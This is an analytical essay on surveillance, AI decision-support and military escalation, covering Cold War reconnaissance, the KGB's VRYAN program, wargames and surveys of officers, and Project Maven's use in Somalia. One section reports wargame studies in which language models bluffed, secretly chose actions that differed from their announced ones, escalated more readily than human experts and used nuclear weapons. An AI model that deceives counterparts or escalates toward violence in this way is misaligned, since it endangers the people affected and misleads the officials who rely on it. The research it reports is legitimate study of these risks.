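Reconnaissance calmed only those who saw the evidence and believed it. Eisenhower could not publish the U-2 photographs without admitting that the flights broke international law. Muszyński-Sulima recounts that Congress doubted the CIA's unexplained figures and kept defence budgets high.

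Good pictures also made a first strike look more practical. In September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen circulated a plan for a small surprise attack on Soviet bomber bases and missile sites. The plan depended on the Soviets having so few of these targets. Kennedy did not adopt it.

### Sixty years of disputes

The Cold War was a single rivalry, so it can't show how much satellites, rather than other factors, kept the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting each other directly. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) uses statistics on pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 to try to isolate the effect of satellites. It compares pairs in which neither state had reconnaissance satellites with pairs in which the potential attacker, the potential target or both had them. For each group, it counts the militarised disputes, in which one state threatens,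 displays or uses force against another, that caused high casualties.

Early and Gartzke found that serious disputes between two states were significantly less likely when either had reconnaissance satellites, and that the effect was strongest when both did. They write in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that the result held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They add in an article for Good Authority, a political science site, that governments with satellites were less likely to suffer a large-scale attack.

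"Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect could still be small, and neither the study's abstract nor these articles give its size. Disputes with many deaths are rare. If 10 in every 10,000 pairs of states had one in a given year, a technology that halved the risk would prevent five of those disputes.

Early and Gartzke's explanation depends on satellites operating openly. A government can expel a human spy it discovers, but it can do little about a satellite it knows about, so a would-be attacker can't count on surprise. This explains why a defender's satellites would discourage attack, but not why an attacker's own satellites would, since they also help it find targets. To explain that, Early and Gartzke use a bargaining argument like Fearon's, in which an advantage that everyone can see usually leads to concessions. If they are right, some of the peace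 in their data consists of weaker states making concessions that a count of disputes doesn't record.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and France all had them before they had reconnaissance satellites, and few governments want a bloody fight with a nuclear power, whether or not it has satellites. States in long-running conflicts are also more likely to acquire satellites, which would create the opposite bias by making satellites look more dangerous than they are.

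Satellites may prevent some crises without making the others less violent. Data from 1957 to 2017 show no effect of satellites on how much violence states used once a crisis had begun. In the same data, the link between satellites and the start or length of crises depends heavily on how powerful the states are and how far apart they are.

In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that Russia could no longer surprise its neighbour, and that without surprise it would need an invasion so large that Putin could hesitate. He invaded the next month. In a later article for 360info, they replied that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. That reply is fair, because one invasion can't refute a claim about how often deterrence works, but the case does expose a weakness in the mechanism. Satellites showed observers the tanks but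 not whether Putin meant to use them, and many still suspected a bluff even though American and British officials correctly predicted several of the attacks.

Surveillance failed to prevent the war in Ukraine, but it mattered more once the war had begun, when it helped Ukraine fight. Early and Gartzke note that some observers credit satellite imagery with speeding up the international reaction, and that Ukrainian units needed to know where Russian armour was before they could ambush it.

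### Shooting down the observer

Reconnaissance aircraft are easier to shoot down than satellites and often carry people, so their losses are a direct test of whether surveillance provokes wider fighting.

| Loss | Deaths | American response |
|---|---|---|
| U-2 over the Soviet Union, 1 May 1960 | None, but the Soviets captured the pilot | Eisenhower approved no more flights over the country |
| U-2 over Cuba, 27 October 1962 | 1 | Kennedy held back a strike on the missile battery |
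| EC-121 off North Korea, 15 April 1969 | 31 | Nixon sent warships but did not strike |
| Global Hawk near Iran, 20 June 2019 | None, as it had no crew | Trump approved air strikes and then cancelled them |

The first loss wrecked a summit between Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The second was more dangerous because Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier to bomb a Soviet missile site in Cuba if it shot down a U-2, and the Soviet officers who fired had no permission from Moscow. On the same day, another U-2, collecting air samples near the North Pole, strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters with nuclear-tipped missiles took off to protect it. By then both governments wanted to end the crisis, and they settled it the next day.

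The North Korean attack on the EC-121, an unarmed Navy aircraft over international waters, killed more Americans than any other incident of its kind in the Cold War, according to HistoryNet. It came at the end of what a CIA article describes as the worst period of North Korean attacks on American reconnaissance, from 1966 to 1969. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that officials recognised early on that any American strike might lead to retaliation and escalation. The historian Robert Wampler told KPBS (2010) that Nixon lacked "a very good menu of options". By the autumn planners had prepared at least two dozen options, but Nixon had long since settled for a show of force. He then resumed the flights with fighter escorts, according to Asia Times. The incident also led to restrictions on American reconnaissance flights around the world,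 as Sadakov (2023) notes in *The hard choice between restraint and retaliation*.

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg thinks retaliation is less likely when a downed aircraft has no crew. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) reports his view that the 1960 summit would probably have gone ahead if the Soviets had shot down a drone instead. The four losses support him only in part. Trump ordered air strikes after the loss of an empty drone, although an earlier loss of 31 lives had led to none. But he said he cancelled the strikes because they might have killed 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

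Lin-Greenberg also warns that leaders use drones in situations where they would not risk a pilot. Suppose a state loses two crewed aircraft a year, and each loss has a 10% chance of causing a wider clash. It switches to drones, and the chance per loss falls to 5%, but it flies so many more missions that it loses six drones a year. The expected number of wider clashes rises from 0.2 to 0.3 a year.

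None of these losses led to war, although four famous incidents can't show how often such a loss would. A mistaken suspicion of spying can also get people killed. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) quotes Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of foreign intelligence at the KGB, as saying that Soviet authorities were "absolutely convinced" the plane was on a reconnaissance mission.

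### VRYAN

Kryuchkov's service also had a computer program meant to warn of a surprise nuclear attack. Its name was VRYAN, a Russian acronym for such an attack, and many historians write it RYaN. No weapon was attached to it, which makes it probably the closest Cold War relative of today's decision-support systems. Much of what outsiders know about the program comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a body that advised the White House. The report stayed secret until 2015. By its account, the system worked like this:

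1. About 200 KGB employees entered data on military, political and economic strength. The database held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War.
2. The program scored Soviet power against a fixed American value of 100.
3. Its designers considered the country safe from an American first strike at 60 and wanted a margin up to 70. Below 40 they would consider it dangerously inferior.
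4. Reports reportedly went to the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, once a month. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

VRYAN's measurement may have been roughly right. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required. But KGB analysts wrongly assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack if it gained decisive superiority, and the score did not test that assumption. The United States had held a huge lead in the early 1960s and had not attacked. *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* (Blank, 2021) treats VRYAN as a warning about building AI predictions on false assumptions.

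People also collected evidence for the project. According to Miles, Warsaw Pact intelligence services planned to look for unusually full car parks at government offices, blood drives, mass slaughter of livestock and officials leaving dinners abruptly. Such a list is dangerous because most of its items have innocent explanations, and an officer whose superiors ask for signs of war has a reason to report them. The board described a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious.

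In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. American intelligence released in 2021 suggests that one Soviet air commander ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, chose not to recommend a matching alert, and the exercise ended without incident.

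Historians agree that relations were very bad and that Soviet intelligence was looking for signs of a surprise attack, but they disagree about how close the leadership came to acting. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) treats the board's report as the strongest evidence that the danger was real, because the board's investigators had access to American intelligence files. Miles, working from Eastern European and Soviet documents, finds no sign that Soviet leaders thought the exercise masked an attack or considered launching one themselves. The claimed link between the computer project and Able Archer rests on the testimony of one defector, Oleg Gordievsky.

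The two accounts also differ on whether the system worked. The board dates the model's first use to 1979. Miles describes a research project whose list of 292 indicators was not finished until 1986, and quotes Kryuchkov telling East German colleagues in October 1983 that the "central and fundamental decisions" still lay ahead. Both accounts could be partly true if the KGB was already running a crude model of national strength while it struggled to build the larger warning system. The board wrote that VRYAN's influence on the Politburo was "not clear" and found no link between the system and any military plan.

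Soviet leaders feared an American attack before they had VRYAN, a program to predict one. The number it produced for them each month could reflect that existing fear, but there is little evidence that this made war more likely.

### How far the record applies to AI

Arming the Predator took new hardware, live firing tests and eventually a new name. Moving an image-analysis program into targeting may take only a data link and a change in who receives its output, and nobody outside the unit would notice. Aircraft may therefore be less useful for predicting how quickly software can change use than for predicting when an armed force will want the change, which is when its analysts keep finding targets they can't pass on in time.

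The statistical evidence on satellites applies less well to AI. If Early and Gartzke are right, the calming effect of satellites depends on each state knowing that others are watching. A government can track a rival's satellites and predict when they will pass overhead, but it can't observe how much the rival's software extracts from the images. AI that detects a mobilisation sooner would make surprise even harder, but it would do less to deter an attacker that underestimated it. Early and Gartzke's data end in 2010, before modern image recognition, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

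Designers of a modern warning system would still face VRYAN's central difficulty. They can let the system learn its weights from data instead of choosing 40,000 by hand, but no one has data on nuclear first strikes between major powers. Officials may be much more willing to trust a modern system, though. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, called the Soviet project a "burdensome waste of time", and a senior party official in Moscow pointed out that American computers had reported flocks of geese as Soviet attacks. Much of that distrust came from experience with bad computers. Officials who use reliable software every day have less reason to doubt a modern system's warnings.

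## Experiments with officers, officials and language models

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The crew probably explains much of the difference, but other things may have changed in that month, and nobody can rerun the first incident with a pilot in the aircraft. Experimenters can do something similar with invented crises by changing one detail, holding the rest fixed and comparing what people decide, although those decisions have no real consequences.

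### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as a planning cell at an American air operations centre. The fictional scenario involved Dakastan, an American ally, and its hostile neighbour Katunia, whose forces shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. In four games the aircraft was a Predator drone, and in the other three it was an MC-12, a small crewed plane, and all four people aboard died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

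All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, while none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border. Players joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". The teams that had lost a crew talked about resolve and bringing the bodies home, and two of them planned to send forces into Katunia to recover them. Even these teams tried to limit the damage. One chose to hit a single missile launcher, and another picked hangars to kill as few people as possible.

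There were only seven games, but all three teams in the crewed games recommended strikes and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes regardless, the chance of random assignment putting exactly those three in the crewed games would be 1 in 35, or about 3%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the games don't measure how large the effect would be in a real crisis.

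Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar story to 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed. This held even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft was rescued or captured alive, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

The players were military planners, who advise on retaliation but don't usually decide on it. A president who worries about voters may choose differently, as Trump did when he at first approved strikes over the loss of an uncrewed Global Hawk in 2019. The games had only one side, so Katunia could not respond. Each team also faced only one loss, and Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a state keeps losing drones. The experiment is evidence about uncrewed surveillance and only indirectly about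 AI, because a Predator has a remote pilot and human judgement remained in place.

Restraint after a loss may also encourage the behaviour that causes losses. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more likely to shoot down a rival's drones. Vercesi (2026), in *The Remote Revolution*, reports a talk in which Lin-Greenberg used the term moral hazard for leaders' greater readiness to start a confrontation when they can use drones, which may lead to more but generally smaller clashes. The seven games couldn't test this, because each began after someone had sent the aircraft.

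### When AI analyses the intelligence

*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) came closer to testing AI in support roles, with two survey experiments on American national security experts. In one, the experts were less likely to take military action when their own side had used AI rather than people to analyse the intelligence. In the other, a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, and the experts thought retaliation more deserved if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved.

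The first result comes from one of the few direct tests of AI in a support role. Contrary to the usual fear, replacing a human analyst with software made force less likely. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on whether the intelligence is right. An expert's hesitation may prevent a war if the software wrongly reports that a rival is about to attack, but it gives the attacker a head start if the report is correct.

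It is also unclear whether the hesitation would last. The study introduced a new tool in a paragraph, so it measured first impressions. It appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, when few officials used AI in their daily work. Experts who have relied on a system for a year without trouble might treat its output like any other report.

The second result is about a weapon, so it bears on AI in combat roles. Americans wanted more retaliation when a machine was to blame, whereas in the drone games they wanted less when a machine was the victim. A state that replaces crews with autonomous systems could therefore be less inclined to retaliate for its own losses, but its accidents could provoke rivals more. The experiment did not test support software, but if the harsher judgement also applies there, a fatal mistake that a rival traces to a faulty image classifier could be more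 dangerous than the same mistake by a tired analyst.

### Which systems officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate invented systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the rating. Each officer rated nine AI systems, which differed in nine features, on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

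| Feature of the AI system | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Collects intelligence | Carries out strikes | +0.07 |
| Operates with maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Operates fully autonomously | Shares control with a person | −0.09 |
| Is subject to international regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Causes the most civilian deaths | 0 to 2 deaths | −0.31 |

Officers trusted AI slightly more for intelligence than for strikes, but civilian deaths affected their trust much more than the system's role did. Moving a system from strikes to intelligence raised trust by about a quarter of a step on the original scale, while moving from the fewest civilian deaths to the most lowered it by more than a full step. Officers also trusted systems that carried out strikes with full autonomy less than the separate effects of role and autonomy would predict.

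Lushenko says the study is about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war. But the officers read about army forces adopting a new technology in a large war, and the level of decision never varied, so the experiment can't show whether officers trust AI more in a headquarters than at the front. Lushenko thinks they probably apply similar standards at every level, and suggests that other researchers test this by adding explicitly strategic scenarios.

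Stated trust also does not reliably predict behaviour. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warns that officers may approve systems they do not trust. An officer who rates a tool 2 out of 5 for trust may still use it all day if the commander has ordered it or there is no other way to keep up with the work.

### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

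Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's advice, is easiest to measure with a task that has a right answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used such a task with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, selected from the participants in an identical 2022 experiment. All were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

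The task went like this:

1. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft and saw whether they were right.
2. They then identified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and with some of the features partly or fully hidden.
3. After each answer, most received advice from what the experimenters described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right in half of the advice conditions and wrong in the other half.
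4. Those who received advice could keep their answer or change it.

The main analysis covers AI advice on the five easier aircraft, where participants could check every feature themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). By the study's measure, both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time.

Both figures need careful interpretation. The 3.9% is a share of all the easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. For wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimated a rate of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets still did much better than the public, but they followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve, rather than the one in twenty-five that a reader might infer from the 3.9%.

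The 45% figure probably overstates algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a recommendation that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement. The AI's advice should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials. Kahn and colleagues counted 229 rejections, which would mean that cadets rejected nearly 90% of the correct advice. Most likely, the count includes cadets who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer. These problems weaken their finding that aversion was much more common than bias.

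Skill could explain part of the difference between the groups. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. But the cadets' advantage remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and experience of AI. They attribute it to military education and training in AI, though they acknowledge that they can't prove this. The cadets also answered three years later than the public, after chatbots had made AI mistakes familiar, and they had volunteered in return for a little course credit.

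The cadets paid more attention to testing than to whether the adviser was a machine. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been through extensive testing and 4.6% when it had not. They changed them 6.5% of the time for AI advisers and 6.1% for human ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their response to testing is mostly reassuring, since a well-tested adviser deserves more weight, but it also means an army could mislead its officers by exaggerating how well it has tested a system.

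### Why a low rate can still matter

If a headquarters receives 1,000 AI identifications a day, the number of errors its staff accept depends on how often the software is wrong and how readily they follow it.

| Wrong recommendations per day | Share that staff follow | Wrong recommendations followed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.3% | about 42 |
| 50 | 8.3% | about 4 |
| 50 | 40% | 20 |

The first row uses the experiment's own error rate. No sensible army would field software that is wrong half the time, so the second row is more realistic. In that row, staff as careful as the West Point cadets would still make four errors a day, or about 1,500 a year.

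The third row shows what could happen if better software made people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The 40% is an invented, illustrative figure. The software makes a tenth as many mistakes as in the first row, but staff still accept about half as many.

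These sums leave out the errors that software prevents. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. A headquarters that follows four wrong recommendations a day might have made ten mistakes a day without the software. To know whether the system helps, researchers would need to compare the same staff's decisions about the same aircraft with and without it.

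The aircraft task also leaves out much of what makes real decisions hard. Participants could see from the wing that the AI was wrong, whereas an officer approving a target from intercepted calls may have nothing to look at. There were no civilian aircraft, nobody opened fire, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. Unlike staff who use such systems in a war, participants worked alone, with no commander asking for more targets.

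The design could detect only one kind of automation bias, acting on bad advice. It couldn't detect omission errors, in which people miss something because the software raised no alarm. These may be more serious in a surveillance role. If software flags 590 vehicles out of 10,000, an analyst who carefully checks every flagged vehicle will still miss a launcher among the other 9,410.

Orders can have the same effect as bias. If a procedure tells staff to accept any recommendation above a certain score, even careful staff will accept bad ones. Kahn and colleagues note that this would be a failure of the organisation, which they couldn't detect in an experiment on individuals.

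### Approving strikes in Israel, shooting in Australia

Two other studies tested people on decisions to use force. The much larger one is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. Its abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) posted in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system used in real targeting, and participants judged proposed strikes. Some received information from the replica and others from human intelligence officers.

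Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people rather than AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) adds that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

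The researchers call the result algorithm aversion, but a gap in approval doesn't show that participants made a mistake. Hesitation is right if the system is less reliable than a good intelligence officer. To show aversion in the strict sense, an experiment would have to include strikes that participants should have approved and count how many they refused because a machine had proposed them.

If explanations closed the gap because participants approved more of the AI's strikes, they also raised the number of attacks. That would be good if they helped participants recognise sound recommendations, but bad if they only made weak ones more persuasive. In an experiment published by the US National Intelligence University (2023), experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI agent gave more explainable recommendations, but they engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms.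 Better explanations may therefore help experts less, even though experts could make the most use of them.

In an Australian study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In 12 short film clips, a stranger appeared carrying a rifle, handgun, camera or phone, and the trainee had to shoot or hold fire. The rules allowed trainees to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

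The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. Trainees seem to have relied on what they saw instead, which worked poorly in one set of clips. Based on the study's model, trainees with clear pictures decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. Correct labels should have helped them avoid that mistake, but there is no sign that they did.

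Dobos and colleagues told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Still, it casts some doubt on the views of both optimists and pessimists, who assume that soldiers will pay attention to what the software shows them.

Both experiments are evidence against the idea that military personnel automatically obey a machine. They are weaker evidence about people who have used one for months. An officer who thinks carefully about each of a dozen cases in an afternoon's experiment may not do the same for the three-hundredth target of the week.

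### What language models advise in a crisis

Other researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, respond to a crisis. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame from Stanford University and its Hoover Institution with national security experts and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study's second version covers 107 experts in 21 teams. In the game, an American carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Teams first choose rules for using a new AI weapon, then respond after it has killed militia members. Each model simulated whole teams, including their discussions.

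GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched the experts on 8. In the first half of the game, both models were more likely to escalate than the experts, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than GPT-4 to fire on the Chinese vessels. After the deaths, there was no clear pattern. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed with one another, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The models were therefore poor substitutes for real teams, whose members differ.

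How a language model behaves in a wargame depends partly on how people set it up. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter added two simple, non-technical interventions to the wargame from an earlier study and substantially reduced the escalation. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. Their result also implies that a careless user could make a model escalate more.

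*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a harsher game. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. On each turn, each leader announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a leader's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

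The models bluffed and reasoned about their opponents' beliefs. They showed no strong reluctance to use nuclear weapons, although large-scale nuclear attacks were rare. When threatened, they escalated more often than they complied. They sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever accommodated the other side or withdrew. Deadlines greatly changed their behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of its games with one, becoming much more aggressive as defeat approached.

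Some of this aggression came from the game's design. Payne's scenarios gave one state a risk-tolerant leader, and every game ended with a winner. The tournament had no human players, so it can't show that people would have been more restrained in the same position. It does show that capable models will use nuclear weapons when their role allows it, which is a good reason not to let one command a nuclear force.

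Experiments in which a language model plays a leader are much weaker evidence about a model in a support role. A model playing a leader chooses an action, and anyone can see whether it is violent, whereas a model that summarises intelligence chooses which facts a person will see. If it reduces 200 reports to ten lines and leaves out the two that show the rival's bombers still parked, the officer who reads the summary gets a more frightening picture, even though the model has recommended nothing and may have no tendency to escalate. Conversely, a model that acts aggressively as a leader could write fair summaries.

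*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes the same problem in targeting, where AI can determine which options reach a commander. Measuring whether officers follow the AI's advice would miss this problem, because officers can't consider options they never see. Experimenters could measure it by giving one group a model's summary and another the full reports, then comparing their decisions. Neither Payne nor Lamparth and colleagues made this comparison.

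### What experimenters have not yet varied

Together, these researchers have varied the crew of an aircraft, the source of intelligence, the quality of advice and how it was explained on screen. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied how much autonomy a system has and measured the American public's support for force, its trust and whom it blamed. None of these experiments followed the same officers through months of use, varied the number of recommendations an officer must handle in a day, or gave both sides in a crisis the same support system and let them respond to each other.

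The largest gap in the experiments is logistics. Armies describe supply and maintenance software as among their safest uses of AI, but no one seems to have tested whether having it changes a decision to fight. Lushenko's officers rated their trust in some systems that relayed communications, which is a support task, but they did not have to make any decisions. Lushenko calls for more experiments on algorithms for intelligence and logistics. A pilot study by Woods, of the company SoarTech, comes fairly close to testing a support task outside intelligence. It gave 263 civilians with no medical training AI advice on which casualties to treat first. The study varied the AI's explanations, and the scenarios had no adversary.

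An experiment on logistics could borrow its design from Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg. Officers would read about a border crisis and a forecast that their brigade's supplies will last for 30 days of fighting. Half would hear that software made the forecast, and half that human staff did. If the officers who heard it came from software were more cautious, AI would be affecting their decisions through how much they trust it, as it seems to when it analyses intelligence.

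But logistics software may matter more because of what it lets an army do. A second version of the experiment could keep the source the same and change the forecast from 10 days of supplies to 30, to test whether officers who can fight for longer are more willing to start fighting. A third could put the officers on the other side of the border. They would learn that the rival's new software has cut its mobilisation time from three weeks to one, and would have to decide whether to call up their own reserves before they know what the rival intends.

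## Project Maven, from video analysis to the 2026 war with Iran

The US military has used Project Maven, an AI programme, in real wars since 2017. It began as software that labelled objects in drone video, and by 2026 it was helping American forces find targets across Iran. Its record is the longest available for any such system and covers real combat, unlike experiments on military AI, which last minutes or hours and involve no deaths. However, the Pentagon discloses so little that it is often hard to tell what the software contributed to a particular strike.

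### Labelling drone video

By 2016 American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose 2026 book *Project Maven* is the source of most public detail about the programme, describes five people who stared at drone footage all day and still missed much of it. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) covers the programme's origins. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed using computer vision, software that picks out and names objects in images. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 for a demonstration in which a white dot appeared on the screen whenever the software recognised a certain object. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026).

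Officials said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said her reporting shows that targeting was the intention all along. Cukor wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and attack. If Manson is right, Maven's leaders planned its move into combat, and the official description in 2017 was misleading about where the programme was going. That makes Maven a poor example of a support tool that drifted into combat.

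The Maven team first deployed its software in December 2017 in Somalia, where American special forces at Baledogle airbase were hunting al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group. The team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would attract little attention. The software assessed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it labelled everything in view. The analysts found the labels distracting and disconnected the software.

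The team then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work beside them and adjust the display. One choice was whether to mark a person with a box or with a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a live raid, the software marked someone hiding in bushes whom none of the viewers had noticed, and some sceptics began to change their minds. But more than half of its detections were wrong. At this stage the software labelled shapes, and people watched the same video, decided what the shapes meant and ordered any attack.

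### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

Strikes in Somalia rose sharply after Maven arrived. In November 2026 the monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept published Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), a joint analysis comparing the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the strikes Airwars attributed to US forces rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed from 25 to 79. Reports of dead or injured civilians followed about 1 in 7 strikes in the first period and more than 1 in 5 in the second.

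About 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes, and about 19 reflect deadlier ones. The earlier strikes killed an average of 0.39 civilians each, and at that rate 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The evidence that strikes became deadlier is weak. About 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, compared with just over 30 of the 153 later ones, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. But as Shabibi points out, the numbers are also no evidence that AI made targeting safer.

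A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate Maven's effects from those of other changes at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump signed a directive that loosened the rules for strikes in much of Somalia. Until then, American forces could normally target a suspected member of al-Shabaab only if they judged that person a threat to the United States. The directive let them kill anyone they considered a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. It also removed the requirement that they be nearly certain a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who led American special operations in Africa at the time, said in The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* that the burden of proof "changed dramatically" and that this led to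 strikes that would not have happened before.

Counts of strikes by year help distinguish between the two explanations. The figures below come from The Intercept for 2016, 2018 and 2019, from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* for 2017, from Common Dreams for the Biden years, and from DeCamp (2026), *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, for 2026. They are lower than Airwars' figures because Airwars also counts ground raids and attacks that the military has not confirmed.

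| Period | US strikes | Targeting rules | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 14 | Strict | Absent |
| 2017 | 35 | Looser from the end of March | Arrived in December |
| 2018 | 47 | Looser | In use |
| 2019 | 63 | Looser | In use |
| Biden's presidency, 2021–2025 | 51 in four years | Tighter | Better and more widely used |
| 2026, to 3 December | 106 | Looser again | In use across the US military |

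Strikes more than doubled in 2017, almost entirely before Maven arrived. If 30 of that year's 35 strikes came in the nine months after the directive, the rate under the looser rules, with hardly any use of Maven, would be 3.3 a month, compared with 3.9 in 2018 and 5.3 in 2019. Maven could account for some of the later increase, but so could other causes. The military credited Somali forces, which had become better at collecting information after raids and using it to find more targets. Shabibi also mentions that lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes and that the military relied more on private contractors.

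The Biden years fit even less well with the idea that software drove the campaign. Maven improved greatly and spread to many more users, yet strikes fell to about 13 a year. Trump's withdrawal of most American troops from Somalia at the end of his first term probably explains some of the drop. Still, the number of strikes has followed the president's policy much more closely than the quality of the software.

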